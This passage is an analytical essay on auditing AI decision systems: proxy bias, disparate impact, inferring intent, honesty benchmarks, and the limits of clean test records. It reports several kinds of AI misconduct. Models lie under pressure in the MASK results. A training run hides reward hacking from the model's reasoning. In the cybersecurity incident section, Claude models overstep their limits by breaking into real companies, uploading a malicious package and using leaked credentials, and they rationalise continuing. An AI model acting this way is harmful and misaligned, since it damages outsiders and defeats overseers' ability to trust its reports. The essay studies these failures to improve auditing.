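| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

The models seem to treat a higher level as a sign of greater need, even when nothing in the examples supports this. Income bands, credit tiers and deprivation scores are ordered and often differ between racial groups, so Wu and Xiao suggest that auditors start with them. An auditor can replace the levels with codes and see whether reliance falls.

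Field names also affect reliance. In a version without examples, renaming the same proxy values from biomarkers to neighbourhood and job terms lowered reliance by 7 to 21 points. Some of this drop is sensible, since a higher "community health index" suggests a healthier area. Either way, an auditor should use the same field names as the system under audit.

### A test on real patient records

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on American hospital records of patients with diabetes, asking it which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's payer, such as an insurer or Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and the source of the admission. Neither affected the outcome in this test. Sonnet never saw the patient's race, but the researchers used it to replace the proxies with values that a similar patient of the other race might have.

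Over 1,200 pairs, the swaps changed Sonnet's choices by an average of 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. But the swaps moved only 42 of the 1,200 target patients into or out of the category for Medicaid and self-pay patients, so the small average change is little evidence about how Sonnet uses that information.

In a second test, the researchers changed every target's payer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid. They also changed the outcome rule so that Medicaid patients had a higher risk. The new rule supported 10.4 points of reliance, but Sonnet's reliance was 40.3 points. An auditor who stopped after the first test could easily have concluded that Sonnet ignores a patient's insurance.

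### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

A model can weight its inputs badly without making many more mistakes. In one comparison, Wu and Xiao gave Sonnet two sets of examples that differed in how strongly the proxies tracked the group. Sonnet ranked 27.3% of pairs wrongly with the first set and 25.8% with the second, but its reliance was 10.1 points with the first and −8.1 with the second. In another comparison, the four models' accuracy differed by about two points, while their reliance differed by 16.7 points.

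A model can rely heavily on a field that predicts nothing and still lose little accuracy, because the field will push some close decisions the right way and others the wrong way. Members of one group may still lose out in most of those decisions.

### Included-variable bias

Wu and Xiao knew which fields were uninformative because they wrote the outcome rule. Auditors of real decisions usually adjust for every recorded difference between people, which risks included-variable bias. In one case, controlling for neighbourhood hid the fact that searches of minority residents were based on weaker evidence.

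The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the company's high-school diploma requirement for certain promotions was illegal. As Grossman and colleagues explain, Black employees were much less likely to have a diploma, and the Court found that having one did not indicate better job performance.

Suppose a company's model promotes employees who have both long experience and a diploma. Suppose also that employees with long experience have an 80% chance of doing well in the new job, that the rest have a 40% chance, and that having a diploma doesn't change either chance.

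| Employees | White, promoted | Black, promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Long experience, diploma | 42 of 42 | 15 of 15 |
| Long experience, no diploma | 0 of 18 | 0 of 35 |
| Short experience, diploma | 0 of 28 | 0 of 15 |
| Short experience, no diploma | 0 of 12 | 0 of 35 |

The model promotes 42% of white employees and 15% of Black employees. An auditor who compares employees with the same experience and diplomas finds no gap.

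Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. In their model, half the employees are Black, half have a diploma, and the chance of promotion for those with a diploma rises steadily with experience. The racial gap in promotion is zero after adjusting for both diploma and experience, but ρ/2 after adjusting for experience alone, where ρ is the correlation between being Black and having a diploma. If 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, as in the table, ρ is −0.4 and Black employees are 20 percentage points less likely to be promoted than white employees with the same experience.

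Leaving out the diploma works here because the diploma predicts nothing. Most real inputs predict at least a little, and leaving those out causes omitted-variable bias.

### Risk-adjusted regression

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) proposes a way to let each factor count only as far as it predicts the outcome. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk, or chance of the relevant outcome, from all the recorded information.
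2. Compare decisions between groups after adjusting for that estimate alone.
3. Work out how much the result would change if the risk estimates were wrong.

The second step fits the equation

Pr(a = 1 | c, μ) = logit⁻¹(θ_c + g(μ)),

where a = 1 means that the decision-maker acts, c is the person's group, μ is the estimated risk, and g describes how decisions vary with risk. If θ_c differs between groups, the decision-maker treats people with the same risk differently.

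In the promotion example, an accurate estimate gives every employee with long experience an 80% chance of doing well. Comparing employees at that level reveals a 40-point gap, since the model promotes 42 of the 60 white employees (70%) and 15 of the 50 Black employees (30%).

The first step is difficult because everyone the model promoted has a diploma, so their later performance can't show whether diplomas matter. The auditor would need other evidence, such as the records of people promoted before the company introduced the rule.

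The paper applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York police to study how often officers frisked the people they stopped. It estimated risk from the people officers did frisk, since only their records show whether they had a weapon.

| Adjustment | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 times |
| All recorded factors | About 1.2 times |
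| Estimated risk only | About 2 times |

The middle figure is low partly because it adjusts for factors like "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some racial groups but which barely predicted whether someone had a weapon. The last figure is higher than the first because white people who were stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%) than Black people (1.5%) or Hispanic people (1.7%) who were stopped.

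In the third step, the researchers supposed that officers had noticed something that wasn't in the records and that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic people still had higher odds of a frisk than white people with the same risk. The gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for location, though it shrank for Hispanic people.

Risk-adjusted regression still depends on choosing the right outcome, such as illness rather than cost in Obermeyer and colleagues' health-care case. The method also assumes that only risk matters. If finding a weapon near a school is more valuable than finding one elsewhere, officers may have good reason to frisk people there on weaker suspicion.

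### One set of decisions, three norms

These methods test different norms. US law distinguishes disparate impact, which need not be intentional, from disparate treatment, which means making a decision because of someone's race or another protected attribute. Wu and Xiao test a third norm, that a model should give each input the weight the evidence supports. They do not decide whether any particular use of a proxy is lawful or fair.

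The promotion model meets one of these norms, as far as its decisions can show, and breaks the other two:

| Norm | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use race | No gap between people with the same experience and diploma status | No violation found |
| No unjustified disparate impact | A 40-point gap between people equally likely to do well | Violation |
| Accurate weighting | The diploma is decisive but predicts nothing | Violation |

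The first result does not rule out disparate treatment. If managers had chosen the diploma rule to keep Black employees out, that would be disparate treatment, but the promotions would look exactly the same.

The researchers who studied New York found a similar split in a simulation of ten million stops in which race played no part in the decision to frisk. Adjusting for all the recorded factors correctly showed almost no racial difference. But compared with white people with the same risk, Black and Hispanic people had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of being frisked, because the simulated officers relied on factors that were linked to race and predicted weapons poorly.

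The same decisions can also warrant different verdicts. Suppose employees with long experience have an 80% chance of doing well if they have a diploma and a 60% chance if they don't, and the company wants to promote anyone whose chance is above 70%. The promotions in the table would then be correct, and the model would be weighting the diploma accurately. An auditor who saw only the promotions could not tell this company from the first one.

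Even then, the company might lose a disparate-impact case. Grossman and colleagues describe three stages. The plaintiff must show an adverse impact, the company must justify it, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that another workable policy would meet the company's goal equally well with less impact. A skills test that picked equally good employees but promoted more Black candidates might be enough. Grossman and colleagues looked for such alternatives in about 1.5 million police stops in California and found that searching everyone above a fixed level of estimated risk could turn up more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps.

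Accurate weighting can also conflict with a ban on using race. If race helps to predict an outcome, as it did for the judge who used it to estimate defendants' risk, accurate weighting requires using it. An auditor therefore has to decide which norm applies before choosing a test.

### What US agencies now enforce

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows, and several agencies changed their rules in 2026. In June the Transportation Department announced it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department said it would no longer treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (Ma, *Education Department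 rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). A 2026 health department rule also ended that department's use of disparate impact (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, followed in August. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency argued disparate impact cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. The federal employment regulator has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

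Agencies can withdraw their own regulations and decide which cases to bring, but they can't repeal a statute. Disparate-impact claims in employment rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Jung and colleagues note that some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws. A worker could therefore still sue over a hiring model with an unjustified racial gap, even if no federal agency would take the case.

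## Can outputs tell a bad aim from a mistake?

An agency that pursues only intentional discrimination has to show why a decision-maker treated one group worse, since the decision-maker may be prejudiced or mistaken about the facts. Rules against lying raise the same difficulty, because a false statement can be a lie or an error.

### Two judges who make the same decisions

Hull uses a small model to show why the marginal outcome test can't separate prejudice from false beliefs.

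In the model, the harm a defendant would do after release, Y*, follows a bell curve within each racial group. The judge sees the defendant's race R and a signal S, which equals Y* plus random noise. The best prediction of Y* combines the group's average with the signal:

E[Y* | R, S] = (1 − λ_R) × μ_R + λ_R × S.

Here μ_R is the group's true average, and λ_R is the correct weight for the signal, between 0 and 1. This weight is lower when the signal is noisier.

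A prejudiced judge knows the true averages but releases a defendant only if the prediction is at most t(R), a threshold that depends on race. A mistaken judge applies one threshold t to everyone but believes that the group's average is m_R. The two judges release the same people if

m_R = μ_R − (t(R) − t)/(1 − λ_R).

To check this, put m_R in place of μ_R in the mistaken judge's prediction. The rule "release if the prediction is at most t" then simplifies to the prejudiced judge's rule. (Hull sets t to zero, which doesn't affect the argument.)

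Suppose both groups have a true average of 40 on some scale of harm, and the signal deserves a weight of one half.

| | Prejudiced judge, white defendants | Prejudiced judge, Black defendants | Mistaken judge, white defendants | Mistaken judge, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average the judge believes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Threshold | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Highest signal at which the judge releases | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

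Later outcomes don't distinguish the judges either, because borderline white defendants have an expected harm of 50 and borderline Black defendants 40, whichever judge hears the cases.

Outcomes can expose other kinds of mistake. If a judge predicts accurately, borderline defendants should become riskier as the judge releases more of a group. Hull proves that when this doesn't happen, accurate predictions of misconduct can't explain the judge's decisions. But the mistaken judge in the table passes this check, because the false average shifts the cut-off without changing the order of defendants within a group. Hull's method would describe this judge as acting on accurate predictions with different thresholds. Hull accepts this and says such descriptions cover only how a judge appears to behave, not what the judge intends.

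An experiment could tell the two judges apart by giving them accurate information, as in work by Bohren and colleagues that Hull mentions. If the mistaken judge came to believe that both averages were 40, the highest acceptable signal for Black defendants would rise from 40 to 60. The prejudiced judge already knows the averages and would change nothing. An auditor can try this on a model by putting the correct figures in the prompt. If the decisions change, a false belief probably caused at least part of the gap. If they don't, the model may have ignored the figures, as the models in Wu and Xiao's study hardly adjusted to evidence about proxies.

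### Preferences and errors in general

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. It describes an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or policy, π = p(R), and tries to work out R.

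Suppose a lending program approves every applicant whose loan would be profitable and rejects the rest. At least three explanations fit:

- The program seeks profit and always picks the best option.
- It seeks losses and always picks the option that serves this aim worst.
- It seeks nothing and mechanically follows a rule that happens to match the profitable choices.

These explanations make the same predictions about every application, so further testing can't distinguish them. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer pairs it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

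Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its rewards. Reversing the sign of both leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so the explanation that the lender seeks losses is about as simple as the explanation that it seeks profits. The explanation that it has no aims is among the simplest.

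They also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex, because a realistic account of human preferences has to include many biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and what counts as simple depends somewhat on the programming language. But the sign-reversal result is enough to show that a preference for simplicity won't identify an agent's aims.

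Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible, because people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest that a few of them, with enough data, might be sufficient to infer the rest.

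What an auditor concludes about the two judges depends on what the auditor assumes. If the auditor assumes that the judge knows the true averages, the decisions imply thresholds of 50 and 40. If the auditor instead assumes a single threshold of 50, the same decisions imply that the judge believes the averages are 40 and 60. A weaker assumption, such as "people don't consistently work against their own aims", rules out the loss-seeking lender but neither judge. To tell the judges apart, the auditor needs evidence about what they knew, such as a training manual that gave the wrong average.

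### When is a false statement a lie?

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that less than 5% of Americans were poor in 2020, when the official rate was 11.4%. The chatbot breaks the norm "do not assert what you believe to be false" only if it believes the figure is false. If it learned the wrong figure in training, it is making an honest mistake.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to separate these cases using more than 1,500 test examples. Each has a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times without the pressure, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. Another language model then extracts the claim from each response so that a program can compare the claims.

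Here is how the method would classify some responses about the poverty rate:

| Answers to neutral questions | Answer under pressure | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Always above 5% | Below 5% | Lie |
| Always below 5% | Below 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Inconsistent | Below 5% | No belief, so not a lie |
| Always above 5% | Avoids the question | Evasion, so not a lie |

The published results cover models from early 2025 and before, so we can infer little from them about the models people use now. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models was clearly honest in more than 46%. The examples that were neither lies nor clearly honest were evasions or cases where the model had no belief on the question. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate but tended to be less honest, so an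 auditor can't use accuracy as a measure of honesty.

Ren and colleagues checked their method by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also questioned GPT-4o after its answers, using a prompt designed to remove the pressure. Its reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This second check is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o could recognise afterwards that an answer was false even if it had not done so when writing it.

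MASK assumes that a model says what it believes when nobody is pressuring it. If a developer trained a chatbot to deny a product defect in every conversation, its neutral answers would match its answers under pressure. Because MASK defines belief partly by consistency, it would treat the lie as the chatbot's belief and classify the chatbot as honest but inaccurate.

MASK also doesn't test for intent. Ren and colleagues build intent into the scenarios by choosing ones where a false answer could plausibly deceive someone and leaving out obvious fiction. They also avoid prompts that contain supposed new evidence, because these might change the model's belief instead of leading it to lie.

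Some of the examples need no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a type of MASK prompt that privately gives the model the relevant facts and then encourages it to tell the user something else. The auditor knows the model had the facts, so a false answer is much harder to blame on ignorance. Companies could test their own customer-service chatbots this way, for instance by describing a known product defect in the chatbot's instructions and having a customer ask about it.

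### Does it help to ask for reasons?

A lender that rejects an applicant may give low income as the reason. An auditor can ask a model for its reasons too, but the answer is another output and may not give the actual reasons for the decision.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the reasons models gave for their choices with the reasons inferred from those choices. They tested four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two options at a time, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that had mattered most.

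For each model and setting, the researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each attribute carried:

logit Pr(chooses A) = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f,

where d_f is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1 and adherence 0.5. If drug A is two levels better on efficacy and one level better on adherence, these contribute 2 and 0.5 in its favour. If the formula predicts that the model will choose drug A, the inferred reason is efficacy.

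On 100 new problems in each setting, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the stated reason matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with it. A random pick from four attributes would match 25% of the time, and a random pick from only those favouring the chosen option would match more often. Stated reasons therefore contain some information about what drove a choice, but perhaps less than 61% suggests.

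In some of the mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally. Stated and inferred reasons disagreed in 42% of the closest quarter of cases, but in only 11% of the quarter with the clearest leading attribute.

The reason inferred from the model's choices could also be wrong, so the researchers tested both the inferred and stated reasons on 314 cases where the two differed. Removing the attribute with the largest inferred effect changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The model's choices seem to be a better guide to its reasons than its explanations are, though neither is reliable for a single decision. If a lending model gives income as its reason, an auditor can use the same test by changing the income and checking whether the decision changes.

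Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training can change this reasoning without improving what the model does, so it may not be more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score, became 61% less frequent during training. Yet signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

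In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning in the first run would have thought the problem was shrinking.

### Honest error or recklessness?

In 2026 Anthropic had to decide what its models had believed when they broke into real companies' systems during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July, and the company found a fourth in August. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

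Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook these for part of the simulation, as the models often wrote in their reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. In its new assessment, Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness, which it defines as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

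In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. These actions fit two explanations. Mythos 5 might have mistaken the internet for a simulation, or it might have been willing to continue even if the targets were real.

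To separate them, Anthropic edited the record of the test and restarted the model from that point. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, better evidence should have prevented it. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, the researchers added technical signs that the systems were real. In 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model then acknowledged that its target might be real, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before.

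Telling Mythos 5 plainly that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. This pattern fits recklessness better than an honest error or a desire to attack real companies, because the model accepted a substantial risk of harming outsiders but mostly stopped when the harm was certain.

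To check whether the model could have recognised the evidence, Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information from the test on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in its written reasoning after about 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. But it still makes it unlikely that the model was simply unable to recognise the evidence.

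The researchers also paused the record at different points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. Within about 200 more actions, the figure had dropped to about 15%, even though it had seen more evidence that the internet was real. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27%, compared with 13%). When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7%.

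Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. Its belief that it was in a simulation may have been sincere but convenient, because it let the model continue the task. Hull's two judges have beliefs that don't depend on their aims, so one can ask whether a bad aim or a false belief is to blame. If a model's aims shape its beliefs, both can be to blame.

Mythos 5's behaviour may also be partly explained by its continuing an established pattern, as much as by its weighing the risk to outsiders. A reminder to stay within the assigned targets made the model stop immediately in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. The restarted runs can't fully separate these explanations, because they began with a record that already contained many of the model's earlier actions.

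Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity. The model's written reasoning called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, a tool that translates internal activity into sentences produced text suggesting that the environment was real. But the tool's output can include fabricated details, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak. The case for recklessness rests mainly on the edited records and the model's answers to questions.

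The same methods gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed how often Opus 4.7 accessed the company's systems (67% of runs, compared with 69% before). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and the remaining access was mostly to read pages and data. A direct prohibition cut the rate to zero.

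Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have made a genuine mistake about whether it had permission. Anthropic still calls the model's behaviour reckless, because it almost never checked. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had.

In another incident, an internal research model attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped. This doesn't prove that it had made an honest mistake, because when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when the company's name was fictional, so the real name did affect its behaviour, but not reliably. When Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had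 failed, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, before it had attacked anyone else.

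## What does a clean test record rule out?

Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, which gave Anthropic incidents to investigate. More often, an auditor runs a few thousand tests, finds no violations and has to decide how much that proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share p of its uses. If an auditor runs n independent tests, the chance that none of them shows a violation is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound on p, the auditor finds the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

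(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 0.1%. A model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But if people use the model ten million times a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 violations a day, and the auditor can't tell from this record whether the true rate is that high or zero. To lower the bound to one violation a day, the auditor would need 30 million clean tests, equal to three days of use.

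Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, made similar calculations for eight public test suites. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, so a clean run gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the violation rate. The largest suite has 2,100 prompts. The table shows how often a model that breaks the rule at a given rate would still get a clean run.

| True violation rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
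|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Kaur concludes that existing suites are large enough to test for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Even this may overstate their usefulness, since the largest suite consists of multiple-choice questions and doesn't measure how often a model does something harmful.

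A skilled search can provide much more evidence than random prompts. Suppose a team of testers reports a serious fault in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. An auditor would need about 4,400 random prompts without a violation to reduce the odds that a model's violation rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by the same factor. But if the team reported a fault in 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, finding nothing would reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5.

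These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to find. Developers often have a model with a known fault that they could use to check their testers, but almost none publish how often the testers find it. Kaur also warns that when a tester writes a hundred prompts, each in response to the last answer, they count as one test rather than a hundred.

### What the rule assumes

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor draws them from the same mix of inputs as real use.

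Test suites often break the first assumption because their writers produce many versions of the same prompt. Suppose 3,000 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 880 independent prompts and raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean record weaker evidence.

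Auditors also need to be clear about whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic sampled five responses from its Claude 2 model for each of 328 prompts. It reported that four of the prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal, but it did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. The published figures therefore give a failure rate per prompt, whereas users would want to know the rate per response.

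The second assumption is harder to meet. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the suites' prompts averaged 0.18 with each other but only 0.06 with the real queries. This difference isn't necessarily a flaw, because the suites imitate people who want to cause harm, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But a bound from such a suite applies only to prompts like those in it.

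Even a representative sample leaves small groups poorly covered. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot with 3,000 prompts, and three of them are in Welsh. A clean record puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate for customers as a whole, but the bound for customers who write in Welsh is 63% because it rests on only three tests.

### Estimating behaviours too rare to see

A count of violations doesn't show how close a model came to committing one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that got a harmless answer in testing may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances to predict violations that testing hasn't yet produced.

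"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" estimates each prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour and tracks how the highest chance grows as more prompts are added. For example, if the highest chance is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 100,000 among 1,000, an auditor might expect about one in 10,000 among 10,000. The paper's forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. At that range, an auditor who ran 3,000 tests could forecast behaviour over three million queries, which is still less than a third of a day's use in the earlier example.

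*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions gave harmful answers to many queries when researchers repeated them, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. One clean answer per prompt is therefore weak evidence about what users will see.

Measuring very small probabilities by asking repeatedly takes too many queries, so the paper combines classical methods for rare events with steering, which pushes a model towards a chosen behaviour. One of these methods is importance sampling. Suppose a steered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely from the original model. The original model then gives those answers 0.01% of the time, and the auditor has measured this rate without waiting for the original to produce one. But the auditor needs to know how likely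 each answer is under both models, and steering usually requires access to a model's internals.

Better estimates still depend on which prompts the auditor considers typical. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of rare answers that use extreme amounts of computing resources in ten models with downloadable weights and two leading commercial ones. The estimates varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts. The paper also notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which tests models on prompts resembling real use, becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

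### Rare in testing, common in use

The bank's problem would be worse if few of its test prompts were in Welsh but many of its customers wrote in Welsh. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models whose behaviour depends on a trigger, a feature of the input that is rare in tests but common in use. In one of its examples, developers test a self-driving car almost entirely without snow, but the buyer lives in a snowy region.

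The auditor runs m tests, without access to real inputs, and uses them to estimate the average harm per use on a scale from 0 to 1. At most a share ε of test inputs contain the trigger, compared with at least a share δ of real ones. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger. The model may be safe and ignore the trigger, or it may be unsafe and behave differently only when the trigger is present. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of these two models, the expected error of any estimate is at least

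(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The proof has four main steps:

1. A single test can distinguish the models only if its input contains the trigger, which has a probability of at most ε.
2. With a probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the m tests contains the trigger, and both models produce the same record.
3. The models' true risks differ by at least δL. If an estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between them, it is off by at least δL/2.
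4. If the two models are equally likely and produce the same record, the auditor picks the wrong side half the time. Multiplying ½ by δL/2 and (1 − ε)^m gives the bound.

When mε is at most 1/6, (1 − ε)^m is at least 5/6, so the bound becomes 5δL/24, or about 0.21δL.

Suppose 20% of customers' messages are in Welsh, and an unsafe chatbot always breaks the bank's rule when a customer writes in Welsh, and only then. Then δ is 0.2, L is 1, and the true violation rate is either 0% or 20%, depending on whether the chatbot is safe or unsafe.

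| Share of test prompts in Welsh | Number of tests | Chance that none is in Welsh | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 160 | 85% | 4.3 points |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5% | 0.2 points |
| 0.001% | 3,000 | 97% | 4.9 points |

The bound is also lower than it could be. If no test is in Welsh, the auditor has to give both models the same estimate, which will be off by at least 10 points for one of them, but the formula gives a bound of only 5 points.

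The middle row again follows the rule of three. Srivastava calculates that if a trigger appears in 0.1% of test inputs, an auditor needs 1,000 tests on average to find it, and 2,996 for a 95% chance of finding it. The bottom row is more worrying, because its trigger is so rare that 3,000 tests provide almost no information about it.

### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who thinks of Welsh can simply write 300 prompts in Welsh. Srivastava's second bound covers auditors who choose each input after seeing the earlier answers, but it assumes a model designed to make this useless. Its triggers lie at random among all possible inputs, so every new input has the same chance ε of being one, whatever the auditor's strategy. The chance of finding any trigger in m queries is then at most mε, and the expected error is at least

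(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

When mε is at most 1/8, this is at least 7εL/32.

This result is much weaker than the first because it depends on ε instead of δ. Triggers scattered at random among all inputs are, on average, as rare in use as in tests. With ε at 0.1%, L at 1 and 125 queries, the bound is about 0.02 percentage points. The theorem in the paper's full text does not support the different bound that the online abstract gives for this case, δL/16, which would be far larger for a common trigger.

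Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption to get a trigger that is common in use but that no auditor can find. Whoever supplies the real inputs must hold a secret key that the auditor lacks. Such a model could exist, but customers writing to a bank's model don't use secret keys. Srivastava acknowledges that all these bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

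*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a 2026 conference paper, finds a similar divide between average performance and rules that must hold on every input. An auditor can sometimes certify a model's average performance across several environments, but needs more tests the more the environments differ. The paper proves that black-box tests can't, in general, guarantee that a model follows a rule on every input, even for fairly simple systems.

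### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model could always tell, and behaved differently as a result, real use would be a trigger that never appeared in tests. In Srivastava's first formula, ε would then be zero, so (1 − ε)^m would be 1 for any number of tests, and more tests would not reduce the bound.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, treats this as a problem of identification. The paper uses four main definitions:

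- An evaluation regime E is a test procedure that lets the auditor see the model's behaviour in a limited set of interactions, H_E.
- An alignment hypothesis θ is a complete account of how the model behaves, in tests and elsewhere. It gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each response a, given the interaction so far, h, and any cues about testing, z.
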